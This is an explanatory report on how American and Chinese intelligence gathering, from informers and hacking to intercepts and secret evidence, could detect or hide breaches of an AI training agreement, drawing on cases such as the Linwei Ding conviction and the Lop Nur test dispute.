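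American spies had evidently penetrated China's closed state, but China undid years of their work in about two years. The size of a spy network matters because sources can report only the breaches they know about. To use invented numbers, suppose a secret training project employs 500 of China's 5,000 best AI engineers, chosen at random, and the CIA has 20 sources among the 5,000. Each source has a 10 per cent chance of being on the project, so the chance that at least one is on it is 88 per cent. If China catches 18 of the 20, that chance drops to 19 per cent. A real project would screen its staff, which would lower both figures.

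The CIA now also recruits in public. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it securely, according to Denver7, and on 1 May 2025 it released two videos inviting disgruntled officials to get in touch. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported more than 5 million views on the first day. A video released in early 2026 follows a fictional army officer troubled by corrupt leaders. By March the campaign had more than 100 million views on YouTube, according to a tally in The Washington Times (2026).

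China blocks YouTube, so these figures are a poor guide to how many officials watched. The CIA claims in CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* that its earlier videos "inspired new sources", but declines to give numbers. Some volunteers may be working for Chinese intelligence, which could use them to pass on false information. China's foreign ministry promised "all necessary measures" against foreign espionage.

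### Intercepts and hacking

The United States shares intercepted communications with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and has also worked with Taiwan. Two former officials told The New York Times that Chinese spies had compromised the NSA's surveillance in Taiwan by infiltrating Taiwanese intelligence. The best public evidence of American hacking in China comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel used them to report that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters.

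Chinese authorities have since made accusations of their own:

- In September 2022 China's national computer virus centre accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research.
- In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three people, whom they named as NSA agents, of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games.
- In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, in a campaign that began in 2022.

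The NSA has not confirmed any of these operations. If the accusations are true, American hackers can get into well-protected Chinese institutions, though China sometimes detects them. None of the three targets is a leading AI developer, so the accusations are only indirect evidence of what the NSA could learn about a training run.

### How analysts judge their own access

For *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Defense Department, interviewed China specialists inside and outside the American government. The paper distinguishes state secrets from mysteries, which have no concrete answer. Someone could steal proof that a company has exceeded a training limit, so that is a secret. Whether Xi intends to keep a promise is closer to a mystery, because there may be no document that answers it.

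Analysts rely heavily on public material to judge intentions and also use it to check what secret sources tell them. So when China closes a public source, secret intelligence becomes less reliable too. Victor adds that Xi has moved important decisions into a smaller circle, which leaves foreign agencies fewer people worth recruiting.

Most of the China specialists Victor describes were worried but thought they could work around the restrictions. Access was far worse in the early 1960s, when the CIA relied on smuggled newspapers and refugees in Hong Kong, and American intelligence struggled to predict China's first nuclear test. CIA director William Burns said in 2024 that he had more than doubled the agency's budget for work on China.

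Official statements about Chinese AI show more about American intelligence priorities than about how much access American agencies have. In July 2025 the White House recommended that intelligence agencies prioritize collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects. A year later the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would pay for wider use of frontier AI models in intelligence collection, according to ExecutiveGov. In their public threat assessment of March 2026, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

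In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told an audience that Americans should always assume China's best AI is "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He cited no intelligence for this. But DeepSeek's first reasoning model had surprised American officials a few months earlier, and a deliberately hidden model would probably be harder to anticipate.

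### What Chinese spies can learn

The clearest court case about stolen AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022 and founded an AI company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023. Google found out late that year, after he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes thousands of stolen pages.

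The judge, Vince Chhabria, later set aside the espionage counts, finding that the evidence did not establish that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026).

Ding's files concerned the design of Google's AI supercomputers. They could help a rival build a similar system, but they would not show whether Google had secretly exceeded a training limit. An employee who could read the company's training logs would be much more useful for detecting a violation. Ding went undetected for about 18 months, and a spy who only read files, without copying them or starting a company, might last longer.

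Hackers can also learn about American policy. In 2023, hackers whom American investigators linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department runs export controls. But an intrusion at an AI company is not necessarily Chinese. Early in 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read staff discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI concluded that the intruder was a private individual. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024.

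Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation, in which several companies rent space in the same data centre, creates opportunities for spying. They estimate that it accounts for about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A tenant or maintenance worker could plant a device near another company's servers, or replace a part with one that sends data elsewhere. Shah and Feldman think this is easier abroad, where American regulators have little power.

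These sources describe a weakness but do not identify a case in which China used it to steal an AI model. The same weakness could help American and allied agencies. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power in South-East Asia, and a spy could get into a shared building in Malaysia more easily than into a guarded one in Inner Mongolia.

The boldest claim comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, which concluded in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. It based this on interviews with researchers, executives, intelligence officers and others. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo describes one case from those interviews, a theft of intellectual property from an AI data centre, without naming the company or the thief. A former OpenAI researcher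 also described security flaws that could have let an attacker steal models. OpenAI replied that these claims seemed out of date.

"Penetrated" could mean anything from one informer in an office to full access to a model's weights. The evidence on distillation suggests that Chinese companies did not have the weights of the best American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the accusations that American agencies made against each company that September. The agencies accused Z.ai, for example, of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and described how the companies used fraudulent accounts to disguise their requests. A company that had the weights would have had little reason to do this, though Chinese intelligence might have had them and not shared them.

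| Claim | Who made it | State of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ding stole Google's trade secrets | Prosecutors | A jury convicted him, and the convictions stand |
| Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government | Prosecutors | A jury agreed, but the judge found the evidence insufficient |
| Six Chinese firms secretly copied abilities from American models | Three American agencies | A detailed advisory, which China calls groundless |
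| China has penetrated every leading American lab | Gladstone AI | Interviews, with no published proof for each lab |

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

If Beijing has good sources in American labs, critics of an agreement are right that visibility is unequal. But China would also have less to fear from secret American cheating, and so one less reason to refuse an agreement. Its spies would help deter an American breach if American leaders expected them to find it. Better security at American labs would protect their models from theft but would also make it harder for Beijing to confirm that the United States was complying.

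### Evidence that stays secret

In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls barred it from buying. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the information came from an informer, an intercepted message or an analyst's inference. If a training limit had been in force, the government might have been sure that DeepSeek had broken it but unable to prove this to anyone else.

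Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep evidence of espionage secret. A detail that only six people knew can lead investigators to the one who passed it on, and CIA sources in China have been killed after being exposed. An agency that publishes proof of a small breach could also lose the source who would have warned it of a large one. For this reason, congressional committees often split their findings into public and classified parts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), for example, added a classified annex on Zhipu's military links to the joint report of November 2026. Readers of the public part cannot judge how strong the classified evidence is.

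The dispute over Chinese nuclear tests shows that a suspicion can stay secret for years and that publishing it may not settle the matter. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (August 2026) stated that China had carried out secret tests at its Lop Nur site and tried to hide them from the international monitoring network. (China has signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it.) The report cited a signal that a station in Kazakhstan picked up on 22 June 2020. The American government first made the accusation public in February 2026, more than five years after the signal. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the network said that its data alone could not establish the signal's cause.

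Secret evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He relied heavily on an informer code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing the story. Because of that episode, foreign governments may want more than an American official's word that China has a hidden data centre.

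A government can respond to a breach without first proving it. Washington could leave an agreement, train a larger model or tighten export controls based on secret evidence, and Beijing could respond to an American breach in the same way. Secret intelligence can therefore protect a country from being the only one to keep a promise. Public proof matters more for getting allies to join in penalties, and a country that cheats loses less if they don't join. The United States can show some evidence to allies in private, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wants it to do so more often, but even private sharing gives more people a chance to leak the evidence.

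International inspectors can sometimes turn a secret tip into public evidence. Scher and colleagues note that governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency intelligence about undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. In 1993 the agency used such information to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was public, though much of the intelligence behind the demand stayed secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. An intelligence agency could then tell inspectors where to look without revealing how it knew.

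### Spying within an agreement

Baker and colleagues want national intelligence agencies to help verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They divide verification into four tasks and think intelligence work could help with each.

| What the other side needs to confirm | What a spy might find |
|---|---|
| Developers produced their declared models in the way they described | Internal training logs |
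| Those models have the properties the rules require | Test results that a developer withheld |
| Known data centres have declared all their relevant work | Records of jobs missing from the official log |
| Nobody is using a hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips | An address, or an engineer who works there |

Spies could also look for breaches that other channels almost always miss. An informer in a military software team might know whether a weapon waits for a human decision, and one in a laboratory might know about an accident that its managers never reported. A cheat can plan around a satellite or a sensor but may not know which colleague is an informer, so even a small network could deter some cheating.

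Baker and colleagues still say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is. They set out detailed research problems for chips and sensors but not for intelligence work, partly because their study was unclassified.

An agreement could protect only some kinds of spying. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, defined to include satellites and the interception of signals. China could comply and still execute CIA informers. Hacking would be especially hard to permit, because an agency that can read a data centre's logs may also be able to sabotage the centre, and a government that found the intruder might assume sabotage was the aim.

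The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the intelligence agencies to report to the president and Congress at least 90 days before the United States joins any AI agreement with a foreign government. The report would cover the other country's export controls, its dealings with countries such as China, and the risk that it would pass on American technology. The committee also asks how the agencies would check compliance with an export licence, but not with the agreement itself.
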